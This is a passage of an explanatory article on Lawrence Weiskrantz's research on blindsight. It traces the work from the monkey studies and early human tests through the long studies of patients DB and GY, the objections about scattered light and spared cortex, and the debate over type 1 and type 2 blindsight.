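# Lawrence Weiskrantz's Research on Blindsight and the 1986 Book Blindsight

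## Vision without the visual cortex: from monkeys to the first human test in 1973

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain, to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Such a person may say that half of the scene is missing and that any answer about it would be a guess, yet answer correctly far more often than chance would predict. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz (1926–2018) named the phenomenon, led much of the research on it, and set out the case for it in his 1986 book *Blindsight*.

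Weiskrantz defined blindsight as visual capacity in a blind part of the field "in the absence of acknowledged awareness", a definition Foley and Kentridge quote in *Type-2 Blindsight*. He included "acknowledged" because an experimenter learns only what a patient is willing to report, and a patient might have some faint experience that he would never call seeing. Researchers still disagree about whether blindsight is vision without consciousness or weak conscious vision that people don't acknowledge. The research started with monkeys, whose behavior didn't match what human patients said.

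### From the eye to the cortex

Most of the signal from the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, travels down the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain. From there it goes to the primary visual cortex, also called V1 or the striate cortex. This pathway preserves the layout of the scene. *Unveiling the Riddoch phenomenon*, a study of people who lost half their sight to a stroke, explains that particular parts of the pathway correspond to particular parts of the visual field, so an injury to one part of the pathway causes blindness in the matching part of the field.

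Each hemisphere has its own V1, which processes the opposite half of the visual field. The eye's optics reverse the image, so light from the right of the point a person is looking at falls on the left half of both retinas. Nerve fibers from those halves run to the left hemisphere, and the ones from the right eye cross over at a junction called the optic chiasm. A stroke, tumor or bullet that destroys the left V1 therefore blinds the right half of the visual field in both eyes, a condition neurologists call hemianopia.

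The eye also sends signals to areas other than V1. In his review *Blindsight revisited*, Weiskrantz (1996) counted ten separate targets of the retina in the primate brain. The route through the LGN to V1 is the biggest, but the others together contain five times as many fibers as the auditory nerve. One of them runs to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, and on through the thalamus to visual areas of the cortex outside V1. Another goes to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and from there to the same areas. Some LGN cells also bypass V1 and connect directly to areas further along, and a number of these cells survive when V1 is gone. Their connections are sparse, but Weiskrantz thought they probably reached every visual area beyond V1.

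Given this wiring, it would be a little odd if losing V1 abolished all vision, but for a long time most experts thought it did.

### Riddoch's soldiers and the older monkey experiments

William James reviewed the evidence in 1890 and wrote that losing V1 on one side causes half-blindness and losing it on both sides causes total blindness. He drew on experimenters such as Hermann Munk, who had operated on monkeys. According to Weiskrantz's historical chapter *Roots of blindsight* (2004), vision without V1 was then considered impossible in humans and doubtful at best in monkeys.

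The First World War left many people with damage to the visual cortex. According to the short biography *Sir Gordon Morgan Holmes (1876–1965)*, the neurologist Gordon Holmes and the eye surgeon William Lister examined more than 400 wounded soldiers. They used perimetry, the standard clinical test for mapping a blind area. The patient keeps his eyes on a central point and reports each small target he sees as the examiner shows them in different places. The places where he reports nothing are charted as blind. Holmes used a hand-held instrument for men who could not leave their beds and larger equipment once they could walk, according to *Gordon Holmes and the Irish spirit of adventure*, and when a patient died he sometimes examined the brain himself to compare the wound with the chart.

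In 1917 another doctor, George Riddoch, described soldiers who could not see a still object in the blind part of their visual field but noticed it when it moved. Riddoch concluded that motion might have its own place in the brain. Holmes disagreed. He held that damage to the occipital lobe, where V1 lies, does not "produce true dissociations of function", meaning that it does not take away one kind of vision and leave another.

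Holmes won that argument for decades, partly because Riddoch's own account had a weakness. According to Zeki (2015) in *Area V5*, Riddoch placed a specialized mechanism for motion inside V1, then the only recognized visual area. It was hard to believe that a bullet could damage V1 but spare the part concerned with movement. The discovery of V5, a separate area specialized for motion, provided a better explanation. V5 gets much of its input from V1 after about 60 milliseconds, but it also gets signals that bypass V1 and arrive in about 30. A wound confined to V1 could therefore leave some perception of fast motion intact. Zeki says that Riddoch's evidence disappeared from the literature and returned only after 1993.

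Riddoch's soldiers showed that a man could be blind in an area on the perimetry chart and still have some vision there, depending on what the examiner showed him. They did not have blindsight in the sense that later made the subject famous, because they said they saw the movement.

Meanwhile, the animal evidence was getting stronger. Heinrich Klüver reported in 1942 that monkeys without V1 on either side could still detect visual stimuli and tell some of them apart. In the 1960s Alan Cowey mapped the blind areas of monkeys with partial damage, using perimetry he had adapted for animals. According to *Roots of blindsight*, he found that the blindness was never absolute and was deepest in the middle of the affected area. Over several months the monkeys became more sensitive and the area shrank, but only if they kept practicing.

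### Helen

The best-known monkey in this research was a rhesus named Helen. Weiskrantz, then at Cambridge, removed her V1, and a year later she seemed completely blind. His doctoral student Nicholas Humphrey doubted it. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), Humphrey recalls his reasoning: "If a frog can see using the optic tectum, why not Helen?" Frogs have no visual cortex and see with the optic tectum, an older structure that corresponds to the superior colliculus in mammals, which Helen still had.

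When Weiskrantz left for a conference, Humphrey took the chance to sit with Helen, play with her, and give her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand, and within a week she would reach out and touch a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles without hitting them and pick peanuts off the floor. *New Scientist* put her on its cover in 1972 as a blind monkey that "sees everything".

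Humphrey did not believe the headline. Helen seemed unsure of herself, and if something frightened or upset her, she would blunder about as though in the dark. He suspected that she doubted she could see. Although she could find her way around, she could not recognize faces or food, according to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*. In his full report on her, *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (1974), Humphrey concluded that she had permanently lost "focal vision", roughly the kind used to examine and identify things, but had kept "ambient vision", the kind used to move around.

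Helen was only one animal, and Humphrey's report says that the surgery removed V1 "almost totally", so leftover cortex might explain her remaining vision. That explanation is weak for the monkey research as a whole, since Weiskrantz points to residual vision in animals with confirmed complete removal. The more serious limit is that nobody could tell what, if anything, Helen experienced. Humphrey based his idea that she doubted her own sight on her behavior, and decades passed before anyone devised a way to test something like that in a monkey.

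### Two ways of testing sight

By the early 1970s, researchers had to explain why monkeys without V1 could make visual choices while people with damage to V1 said they were blind. One explanation was that the species differ, which Foley and Kentridge call an understandable assumption. They add that most researchers also took for granted that the monkeys' remaining vision was conscious. On that view, the monkeys could see a little, the patients could not see at all, and humans depended more on V1.

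Weiskrantz compared how monkeys and patients were tested. An experimenter might show a monkey two panels, with a peanut behind the lit one, and conclude that it can tell them apart if it picks the right panel often enough. In a clinic, the doctor instead asks the patient whether he sees a light, and marks that spot as blind if he says no. The clinical test therefore recorded what the patient was prepared to call seeing, rather than what he could do with visual information, which is what the monkey's score measured. Werth (2022), in *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, makes the same point about perimetry today, where the instruction to press a button on seeing a light assumes that "seeing" means consciously seeing.

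The difference in testing was not the only possible reason for the mismatch. A surgeon can remove a monkey's V1 fairly cleanly, but strokes and wounds in people almost always damage neighboring areas too, including those that receive the bypass routes. Weiskrantz notes that monkeys also lose much of their remaining vision when the damage spreads beyond V1. The monkeys also had months of rewarded practice that patients lacked, and Cowey had found this practice essential. These differences probably explain part of why, as of 1996, only a minority of patients with V1 damage had shown blindsight when tested. But patients might still have had residual vision, and the obvious way to find out was to test them the way the monkeys had been tested.

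Another problem with yes-or-no questions about seeing is that the answers depend partly on what psychologists call the response criterion, which is how strong an internal signal has to be before a person says "yes, I saw it". Two people lying awake in the same house may hear equally well even if one gets up at every creak and the other only for breaking glass. Counting how often they get up would wrongly suggest that the second has worse hearing. Similarly, a patient might have a weak signal from the blind side but say "no" every time because it is nothing like the vivid sight he has on the other side.

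Forced choice is a way around this. The subject has to pick one of a fixed set of answers on every trial, guessing if necessary, so "I didn't see anything" is not an available answer. The experimenter then compares the score with the chance level, the score that blind guessing would produce in the long run. With two equally likely alternatives this is 50 percent, and with five it is 20 percent. The order has to be random, since a patient could beat chance without any vision if the light simply alternated between left and right. (A person's criterion can still affect some tests of this type, particularly when the two answers are "light" and "no light", and this became important in later disputes.)

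Suppose a patient makes 30 guesses between two alternatives and gets 26 right. How surprising is this? There are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences of right and wrong answers, and if he is only guessing they are all equally likely. The number of sequences with at least 26 right answers is

C(30,26) + C(30,27) + C(30,28) + C(30,29) + C(30,30) = 27,405 + 4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1 = 31,931,

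where C(30,26) stands for the number of ways to choose which 26 of the 30 answers are the right ones. Dividing 31,931 by 1.07 billion gives about 0.00003, so luck alone would produce a score this good about 3 times in 100,000.

Weaker abilities take far more trials to detect. A patient who gets 18 out of 30 is right 60 percent of the time, but someone guessing would do at least that well in almost one run out of five. Over 300 trials, a guesser would reach 60 percent only about 3 times in 10,000. This is one reason that blindsight research has relied on a few people tested at great length. Weiskrantz says that the sessions are tiring and that subjects are often uncomfortable about being told to guess about things they cannot see.

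A high score shows that information about the stimulus influenced the patient's answers, but does not by itself establish which route the information took through the brain or whether the patient had any experience of the stimulus.

### Pöppel, Held and Frost

Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost published the first such test on people in *Nature* in 1973, under the title *Residual visual function after brain wounds involving the central visual pathways in man*. Their patients had blind areas in which they said they saw nothing. The experimenters flashed a light in the blind area and told the patients to move their eyes to where they guessed it had been. (Werth says the patients pointed to the place, but Weiskrantz lists eye movements among the responses in this early work.) The guesses were related to where the light had been. Foley and Kentridge also credit a 1973 paper by Richards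 with finding residual vision that patients did not report.

Asking the patients to move their eyes was sensible because they did not have to describe a light they denied seeing, and because the superior colliculus, which helps control eye movements, still receives signals from the eye after V1 is damaged.

Werth describes a later experiment of the same type, which he ran with Josef Zihl. The patient had lost the right half of his visual field to a stroke. He held his head still and looked at the center of a large bowl while the experimenters flashed a spot of light for a tenth of a second at one of five positions along a horizontal line on his blind side. A sound signaled each flash, and he then looked to where he guessed the light was. The light had always gone out before his eyes began to move, so he could not search for it, yet where he looked clearly correlated with where the light had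 been. Another man in Werth's review, known as HU, had only to guess whether a light was present. He was right on 99 percent of 290 trials while maintaining that he had never seen a light.

The 1973 result could have had ordinary explanations. Light scatters inside the eye, so a flash on the blind side can cast a faint glow onto the part of the retina that serves the good field. The glow would be stronger when the flash was close to the border between the two fields, so it could give a rough clue to position. A patient whose gaze drifted toward the blind side would also bring the flash into his good field without knowing it. And nobody could say precisely how much of V1 a wound had spared, because the brain scans that later researchers used for this did not yet exist. To answer these objections, Weiskrantz needed a patient whose damage was documented and who would put up with years of guessing.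 He found one in DB, who had had part of his visual cortex surgically removed.

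## Patient DB and the 1986 book

DB was born in 1940. When he was 26, an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels) showed an arteriovenous malformation, a tangle of abnormal vessels, at the tip of his right occipital lobe. A surgeon removed it in 1973. The operation relieved his symptoms but left him blind in the left half of each eye's visual field. *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, 2007) quotes the surgical notes from the 1986 book. According to the notes, the surgeon cut forward about 6 centimeters from the back of the brain, and the tissue removed "was thought to include the major portion of the calcarine cortex", where V1 lies.

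A surgeon had planned the cut and recorded what he removed, so DB's injury was more like the lesions Weiskrantz had been making in monkeys than a stroke or a wound would have been. Weiskrantz called the blind half of DB's visual field "absolutely blind" and wrote that DB reported seeing nothing there, in a passage Phillips quotes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). Some sight returned in the upper part in 1976, but the lower left quarter stayed blind throughout, so Trevethan's team later did all their testing there.

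### The 1974 experiments

Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington, Michael Sanders and John Marshall published their experiments with DB in the journal *Brain* in 1974. They started with the same kind of eye-movement task that Pöppel, Held and Frost had used in their 1973 paper. Overgaard and Mogensen (2014) report in *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* that DB's eye movements corresponded only weakly to the position of the light. On its own, this result would have added little to the 1973 paper.

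In the second experiment DB reached for the target with a finger. This time, where he pointed matched the target's position very clearly, especially when the target was large. This is a bit surprising, because the superior colliculus's role in eye movements might suggest that the eyes would do better than the hand. The result also meant that a patient could look almost completely blind on one test and do well on another that required the same information.

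Pointing only requires knowing where something is. The remaining experiments tested whether DB could also tell what it was. He had to say whether a line was horizontal or vertical, or whether a figure was an X or an O. He scored well above chance on these tests too, and his scores rose as the stimuli got bigger.

The X and O result is weaker evidence for shape recognition than it seems. An X consists of two slanting lines and an O has no straight lines, so someone who can tell the directions of lines apart could pass the test without recognizing either figure. Weiskrantz apparently had doubts too, since he put "form" in quotation marks in his book's chapter on the subject.

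The effect of size also has two possible explanations. A bigger stimulus gives any surviving pathway more input, so weak vision should improve with size. But a bigger stimulus also scatters more light into the intact half of the visual field, a point critics later emphasized.

The word "blindsight" first appeared in print earlier the same year, in the title of a two-page paper in *The Lancet*, "'Blindsight': vision in a field defect". The same four people wrote it, with Sanders as first author. According to the *Supplementary material from "Lawrence Weiskrantz. 28 March 1926—27 January 2018"*, the Royal Society's memoir of Weiskrantz credits him alone with coining the word, but the cover of the 1998 reissue of his book credits "Professor Weiskrantz and his collaborators".

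### Ten years of tests

Weiskrantz went on testing DB intensively for ten years and reported the results in *Blindsight* (1986), a 187-page book in three parts. The first part covers the background, DB's medical history and the early tests. The second has fifteen chapters, most of them on a single kind of test. In some tests, DB reached for targets in random places or judged whether anything was there. Others measured how fine a pattern and how small a movement he could detect, and whether he could detect a light that came on slowly. DB also matched stimuli, either across the two halves of his visual field or within the blind half. The third part reviews other researchers' patients and discusses what the findings might mean.

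One chapter reports "double dissociations" between form and detection, meaning that one part of the visual field was better at detecting that something was present and another part was better at telling shapes apart. If blindsight were only weakened ordinary vision, the blind field should not do better than a given part of the good field on one task and worse on the other. A double dissociation is therefore a reason to think that the blind field works differently, provided the comparison between the two places is fair. In DB's case the comparison had a problem, which Weiskrantz returned to twenty years later.

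A reviewer in *Neuropsychologia* liked that the book included "informal attempts, failures, anecdotes" and DB's own remarks along with the measurements. The remarks proved important because DB did not always say that nothing had happened. *Seeing without Seeing?*, a study of another patient, reports that he described having "feelings" when stimuli appeared in his blind field, and that this led Weiskrantz to distinguish patients like him (later called type 2) from those who report no experience at all (type 1).

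DB's feelings illustrate why Weiskrantz put "acknowledged" in his definition. With that word included, he did not have to decide whether a feeling that DB refused to call seeing was a visual experience. Phillips collects several later definitions that drop the word, including Milner's (1998) description of blindsight as residual visual function "unaccompanied by visual awareness". Phillips objects that these definitions treat the lack of a report as proof that there was no awareness, and DB's test scores could not prove that.

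For the reissue of *Blindsight*, Weiskrantz (1998) added an introduction on some of the advances since 1986. For the second edition, Weiskrantz (2009) kept the original text and added substantial new chapters, first on what he had learned about DB since 1986 and then on other new research.

### Stray light, spared cortex and caution

Some skepticism about blindsight in people survived the work with DB, although Scientific American has written that the work "shattered the skepticism." In 1983, three years before the book came out, the University of Liverpool psychologists Campion, Latto and Smith reviewed the published studies in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* and concluded that nobody had made an adequate case for blindsight. They thought either stray light or a spared remnant of V1 could explain every result. They also suspected that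 patients see very faintly and are too cautious to call it seeing, which is the "near-threshold vision" in the title.

They also ran experiments to test how well people perform with scattered light alone. In one, they tested hemianopic patients and varied the amounts of direct and scattered light from the stimulus. In the other, people with normal sight responded to targets inside their natural blind spot, the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The disc has no light receptors, so a person can detect a target there only if some of its light spreads to the surrounding retina. When scattered light was the only cue, the subjects still performed well, in much the way that blindsight patients do.

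These experiments showed that stray light can produce good scores, but not that it produced DB's. Still, the 1974 results were open to the objection, because DB did better with larger stimuli, which scatter more light. Even the test with lines might be affected. A horizontal line reaches closer to the good half of the field than a vertical line of the same length and center, so the glow on the good side could differ slightly between the two. After enough trials, a patient might learn to use that difference without realizing it.

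The best answer to this also came from the blind spot. The left eye's blind spot is on the left side of its view, so DB's was inside his blind half. Suppose the experimenter shines a small light onto the optic disc and asks DB to guess whether it is there. If enough light scatters into the good half, he should beat chance. If he does no better than chance, the experimenter moves the same light slightly off the disc, onto retina that has receptors but serves the blind field. The light has hardly moved, so about as much of it should scatter into the good half as before. If DB can now detect it, the signal must have come from the blind field itself.

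In his 1996 review, Weiskrantz says that blindsight subjects reliably detect a light in the blind field around the optic disc, even though the same light is "absolutely undetectable on the disc." This is a very good control because it measures the scatter in the patient's own eye, whereas Campion and colleagues had shown only what scatter could do in general. The control covers only lights of the size and brightness used in the test, so a researcher who shows a patient something much larger or brighter would need to repeat it.

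Weiskrantz responds to the worry about drifting eyes by saying that experimenters had often recorded eye position continuously in a variety of tasks and could confidently rule out drift.

On the question of caution, he points to experiments that changed the response criterion. The subject's sensitivity to a light in the blind field stayed the same over a range of criteria, so the patients' ability to detect the light is not a side effect of how willing they are to say "yes". But I don't think this settles whether they see it faintly. A patient's sensitivity could stay the same even if he had a dim experience that he never thought worth mentioning. This part of the 1983 criticism lasted longer than the others, and it was later stated more exactly using signal detection theory, a mathematical way of separating sensitivity from caution.

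Weiskrantz could not answer the remaining objection for DB, that some of the cortex had been spared. The surgeon's notes refer to the "major portion" of the cortex in question, so a smaller part may have survived. A brain scan might have shown what was left, but according to Phillips, nobody has carefully mapped DB's injury because he has metal clips in his brain. The return of some sight in 1976 also suggests that the damage was less permanent in some places than in others. The monkeys with confirmed complete removals are evidence that a primate can see something without V1, but they don't establish that DB was doing so.

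Campion and colleagues had argued that behavior alone could probably never establish blindsight, and that researchers had to connect what a patient can do with independent evidence about his anatomy. This made DB an awkward case, because Weiskrantz had ten years of behavioral data on him but almost no anatomical evidence. Researchers needed patients whose brains they could scan, and GY became the most important of these.

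### The 2007 retest

Weiskrantz tested DB again after a gap of 17 years and described the new sessions in *Prime-sight and blindsight* (2002). In 2003 an automated perimeter showed that DB was blind in the whole left half of his visual field, including the upper part where some sight had returned in 1976.

Trevethan and her colleagues began with large patches of stripes that were easy to detect because they had almost the maximum contrast and flickered ten times a second. DB was considerably more sensitive to them than ten other patients the group had tested earlier. The experimenters then made the patches smaller and fainter and stopped the flicker. DB kept scoring above chance, even when the experimenters had trouble seeing the patterns themselves. They decided to find his limit and to compare his blind side with his good side.

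The experimenters used a patch of fine stripes 2 degrees across, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. Its contrast was 7 percent, meaning that the lightest stripes were 7 percent brighter than the gray background and the darkest were 7 percent dimmer. The background's brightness was 37 candelas per square meter. The patch appeared for two seconds, 8 degrees to the left or right of the point DB was looking at and 8 degrees below it, while the experimenters monitored his eyes.

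Each trial had two time intervals, and the patch appeared in one of them. DB pressed a button to say which, guessing if he had to. He then pressed one of two other buttons, "aware" or "unaware", with instructions to choose "unaware" only if he had no awareness of any kind.

When the experimenters tested the two sides in separate blocks, DB was right on 50 percent of the trials on his good side, which is chance, and on 87 percent (26 out of 30) on his blind side, which is far too high to be luck. He reported no awareness of the patches on his good side but reported awareness on 80 percent of the blind-side trials. He described this awareness as "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen" and denied that it was anything like the vision on his good side.

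DB found the good-side trials tiring but said the blind-side ones "are no problem, I'm just guessing". He may therefore have been straining to see on the good side and relaxing on the blind side. To prevent this, the experimenters mixed the trials together so that he could not know which side came next. He still did better on the blind side, scoring 84 percent against 56 percent on the good side, over 50 trials each. His sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well a person tells signal from no signal regardless of how cautiously they answer, was 2.03 on the blind side and 0.34 on the good side.

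A second experiment varied the contrast, with the two sides in separate blocks again:

| Contrast of the pattern | Correct, blind side | Correct, good side |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | not tested |
| 4% | 55% | not tested |
| 6% | 77% | not tested |
| 8% | 92% | 60% |
| 12% | not tested | 72% |
| 15% | not tested | 77% |
| 20% | not tested | 88% |

DB could detect the pattern at 6 percent contrast on the blind side but needed 12 percent on the good side.

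To check whether DB's good side was unusually bad, the team gave the original test to six people aged 61 to 68 with normal vision. They averaged 57 percent, not reliably better than chance. DB did not score significantly worse than they did on his good side, and he scored significantly better on his blind side.

The 1986 book had already reported that DB detected some things better on his blind side, but Trevethan and colleagues explain why that comparison was unfair. Weiskrantz had tested the blind side about 18 degrees from the center of vision and the good side at 73 degrees, where anyone's vision is poor. He had also compared both sides at 80 degrees, where only one eye can see each side. DB's right eye, which saw the good side, was less sensitive because of earlier surgery. The new experiments tested both sides at the same distance from the center, and DB still did better on the blind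 side when the team tested each eye separately.

The result also makes stray light a very unlikely explanation. A patch of fine stripes with the same average brightness as the background adds no light overall, and scattering would blur the stripes into the surrounding gray. DB's good side couldn't detect the pattern at that distance from the center of his vision even when it was shown there directly. If his gaze had drifted toward the patch, he could have seen it better, because people see fine detail best at the center of their vision. But the drift would have had to favor the left side even when DB did not know where the next patch would appear.

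The possibility that some of DB's V1 was spared is harder to rule out, although it would be strange if a remnant of V1 did better than intact V1. The result also comes from testing only DB, with one type of pattern at one place in his visual field, and he may not be typical. His blind field responds best to striped patterns with about 3 cycles per degree, while other patients do best with about 1.

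When trials on DB's blind side were mixed with trials on his good side, his accuracy on the blind side hardly changed, from 87 to 84 percent, but his reports of awareness fell from 80 percent of trials to none. If his reports were accurate both times, he did about equally well with the feeling of awareness and without it, so he didn't need it to get the answer right. But the pattern was the same in both sets of trials, and DB may still have had the feeling but stopped counting it as awareness when he compared it with trials on his good side.

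## Patient GY and the two types of blindsight, 1980 to 2002

GY was eight when a road accident caused bleeding inside his skull, and almost all of the V1 in his left hemisphere degenerated. He lost the right half of his visual field. Phillips quotes him recalling that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". Researchers had begun testing him by 1980 and continued for decades, and he has taken part in more studies than any other blindsight patient.

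Unlike DB, GY could go into a scanner. The scans showed that a small piece of his left V1 had survived at the occipital pole, the rearmost tip of the brain, which handles the center of vision. Perimetry results were consistent with the scans. GY reported bright spots out to a little over 3 degrees from the point he was looking at, and along the vertical line between the two halves of his visual field, but he consistently missed them elsewhere on the right. Experimenters could therefore keep their stimuli well away from the part of the field served by his remaining V1.

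GY may be unusual because he was young when injured. Phillips mentions scans suggesting that the wiring of GY's cortex reorganized a good deal after childhood, and animal research also suggests that age at injury matters. Someone who loses V1 to a stroke at sixty may not be able to do what GY does.

### Could small pieces of V1 explain blindsight?

In 1992 Fendrich, Wessinger and Gazzaniga described a patient who had lost half of the visual field to a stroke. Their eye tracker kept the image on the same part of the retina when the eyes moved, so they could test the blind area point by point. The patient detected nothing in nearly all of it, but in one island about 1 degree across, the patient detected stimuli better than chance while reporting no awareness of them. An MRI scan showed that a little of V1 had survived. Gazzaniga's group suggested that blindsight requires some intact V1, and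 that patients who seem to see without V1 are using surviving parts of it.

Weiskrantz pointed out that this patient also had some spared central vision, and that the surviving V1 might have served that vision instead of the island. He accepted that leftover V1 could explain a case like this one, but not GY's. GY could follow a moving target with his hand, copying straight and curved paths, anywhere in his blind field. He would need a great many islands, spread over the whole area, to do that. Weiskrantz and two colleagues also tested GY with an eye tracker and the same settings Fendrich had used, and found no islands.

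Weiskrantz also cited evidence that monkeys can still see something after surgeons have removed V1 completely. Gazzaniga's group replied that this might not be true of people. Weiskrantz answered that rhesus monkeys perform very much like humans on tests of vision, but this only partly meets the objection, since two species could see equally well with V1 and still differ in what they can see without it. Evidence from people is more convincing. Chokron, Perez and Peyrin (2016), in *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*, cite studies that found abilities like blindsight in patients who had lost all of V1.

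A patient's blind field could be patchy even if no islands of V1 survive. After V1 is lost, many of the retinal cells that send signals toward it also die. Weiskrantz suggested that this loss in the eye could leave some spots more sensitive than others.

Spared V1 probably explains blindsight in some patients. *Type 2 blindsight and the nature of visual experience* (Brogaard, 2015) gives the example of RD, who described moving lights as "balls of fire", probably because of spared V1. But spared V1 is a poor explanation of blindsight in general, and GY's case is good evidence against it.

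### Awareness without V1

The scans that supported Weiskrantz's case against the islands theory conflicted with his own definition of blindsight. In 1993 Barbur, Watson, Frackowiak and Zeki used positron emission tomography (PET) to map blood flow in GY's brain while he judged which way a bar was moving in his blind field. He judged correctly and was aware of the movement. The team detected activity in the motion area V5, area V3 and part of the parietal lobe, but none in V1. They concluded that a person can have conscious visual perception without V1.

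PET could have missed a small amount of V1 activity, although later functional MRI studies of GY also found none. It is harder to determine what GY was aware of. According to Weiskrantz, GY said that he did not "see" or "sense" anything but "knew" that something had moved and in which direction. Weiskrantz agreed that this was conscious awareness and that the scan was therefore relevant to whether people need V1 to be aware of motion, but he doubted that GY's awareness amounted to seeing.

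GY's awareness also depended heavily on the stimulus. He reported awareness of things that moved fast, contrasted strongly with the background, or appeared and disappeared abruptly. The effect of speed fits Zeki's explanation for Riddoch's soldiers. Signals from things moving faster than about 22 degrees per second take the route to V5 that bypasses V1, while signals from things moving slower than about 6 degrees per second go through V1 first.

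### The commentary-key experiment

If GY was aware of some stimuli and not others, experimenters needed to record his awareness on every trial instead of asking him about it afterward. Weiskrantz, Barbur and Sahraie did this in an experiment they published in 1995. A small spot moved across GY's blind field in one of two directions, and he had four keys. Two were for the direction, and he had to press one of them even if he was guessing. With the other two, the commentary keys, he reported whether he had had any experience whatever of the event, no matter how slight. (Trevethan's team later gave DB "aware" and "unaware" buttons for the same purpose.)

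In one version the spot moved 20 degrees, about the width of two fists at arm's length, at 15 degrees per second, so each movement took about 1.3 seconds. When the experimenters reduced the contrast by making the background brighter, GY reported any awareness on a much smaller share of trials, but he still got the direction right, even when he reported no awareness.

In the other version they varied the speed and kept the distance at 20 degrees. When the spot moved slowly, GY reported no awareness but still judged the direction well. Weiskrantz concluded that GY could judge direction under a much wider range of conditions than those in which he was aware of anything.

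Comparing GY with himself gives better evidence than comparing an aware patient with an unaware one, because two patients might have different injuries or use the word "aware" differently. GY did one task with one kind of stimulus, and only his reports of awareness fell sharply. Weiskrantz also saw a use for the result in brain scanning. If GY is equally accurate with and without awareness, then a difference in brain activity between the two conditions should be related to awareness and not to how well he did the task.

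But it isn't clear that GY was perceiving motion on the slow trials. The spot ended up 20 degrees from where it started, so he could have worked out the direction from its positions alone. Kentridge, in *What is it like to have type-2 blindsight?*, compares this to noting where an object is, shutting your eyes for a while, and opening them to find it somewhere else. You would know that it had moved, and which way, without seeing it move. Later experimenters blocked this strategy with a display of many short-lived dots that drift in one direction on average, so following a single dot doesn't help. People with normal sight see the drift easily, but blindsight patients fail the test completely.

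GY's judgment was also easy, between two directions and over a long path, so the 1983 objection about cautious reporting applies here too. Foley and Kentridge describe later work suggesting that caution could explain the gap between performance and awareness for moving stimuli, but not fully explain the gap for still ones.

### Type 1, type 2 and Riddoch syndrome

Weiskrantz divided blindsight into two types to account for these results. In type 1, a person responds correctly to a stimulus but reports no awareness of any kind. In type 2, the person reports some experience of an event in the blind field but denies that the experience is seeing.

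Scholars disagree about when Weiskrantz introduced the labels. Foley and Kentridge trace type 2 to the 1995 paper, and Kentridge's own article cites a 1997 book. Macpherson (2015), in *The structure of experience, the nature of the visual*, dates the distinction to 1998 and quotes Weiskrantz's definition from that year. In his 1996 review he still wrote about an "awareness mode" and an "unawareness mode", so he had the idea by then but probably settled on the names in the next two years.

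Foley and Kentridge call the common practice of labeling people "type 1 patients" and "type 2 patients" an error. Most people with blindsight have type 1 for some stimuli and type 2 for others, depending on factors such as contrast and how suddenly the stimulus appears. The type can also differ between features of the same object. Macpherson imagines a red X moving through a patient's blind field. The patient might be aware that something moved, guess correctly that it was an X without being aware of any shape, and be unable to guess its color. That would be type 2 blindsight for motion, type 1 for shape, and plain blindness for color. GY shows a similar mixture, since he can name the colors of lights in his blind field without any experience of color.

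Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche described GY's abilities differently. In *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), they reported that his ability to discriminate stimuli went together with his awareness of them. They proposed that discrimination and awareness are separate capacities, very tightly coupled in people with normal sight, and that damage to V1 loosens the coupling "only slightly". Most of the time GY would have both or neither. Occasionally he would discriminate without awareness, which they called agnosopsia, or be aware without being able to discriminate, which they called gnosanopsia.

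Their brain scans were consistent with this. V5 was active whenever something moved in GY's blind field, whether fast or slow, so it seemed to be involved whether or not he was aware of the movement. It was less active when he discriminated without awareness. Awareness also came with more activity in the reticular activating system, a brainstem network that controls alertness.

Some authors, including Brogaard, as well as Chokron and colleagues, treat type 2 blindsight and Riddoch syndrome as the same thing. This is a little misleading because Zeki and ffytche used "Riddoch syndrome" for the whole pattern, including the trials on which GY discriminated without awareness, which Weiskrantz would call type 1. Researchers who prefer "Riddoch syndrome" also generally think that the patient has a visual experience of motion, while Weiskrantz defined type 2 by the patient's denial of seeing. Macpherson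 prefers "type 2" because "Riddoch syndrome" refers to motion, while type 2 also covers awareness of other features.

Zeki and ffytche's correlation is consistent with the 1995 experiment. Fast, high-contrast stimuli are easier to discriminate and more likely to produce awareness, so a test that mixes easy and hard stimuli will usually find accuracy and awareness rising together. In the 1995 experiment GY's accuracy was high throughout, which left little room for it to rise with his awareness. Both groups agreed that he sometimes got the direction right while reporting no awareness, but they disagreed about whether those trials showed a separate kind of vision or the weak end of a single kind. Weiskrantz hoped to find out by measuring which patterns GY responded to best with awareness and without it. With awareness, GY was most sensitive to patterns of about 1.3 stripes per degree flickering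 ten times a second, but as of 1996 nobody had measured how his sensitivity varied across patterns without awareness.

A later patient, known as ST, showed awareness without discrimination. He had lost V1 on the left to a stroke. In *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (2023), Beyh, Rasche and colleagues, including Zeki and ffytche, asked him to judge whether a checkerboard in his blind field was drifting up or down and to rate his certainty from 1 to 3. He was right 84 percent of the time with coarse checkerboards, and always right when these were also fast and high in contrast. With fine checkerboards that were fast and high in contrast, he scored at chance, yet his average certainty was 2.65. On about half of the trials with no checkerboard, he was still moderately or very certain of the direction. A patient's report of awareness can be wrong about what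 was there, which is a reason to include blank trials whenever commentary keys are used.

### The 2002 exchange

Zeki attacked the two-type scheme in April 2002, when he reviewed *Out of Mind*, a collection of papers on unconscious processes, for Times Higher Education. He wrote that the theory of blindsight got much of its force from GY, whom researchers had studied "on an almost industrial scale", and that the 1993 study had dealt it a "grievous blow" by showing that GY had conscious vision without V1. He did not mention that he had helped carry out that study. Zeki described what followed as a "damage-limitation exercise", in which blindsight's defenders admitted that conscious vision was possible without V1 and then split the phenomenon into categories, only one of which fitted the original definition. They had also moved from arguing about whether GY was conscious of the stimuli to arguing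 about whether his consciousness was "visual".

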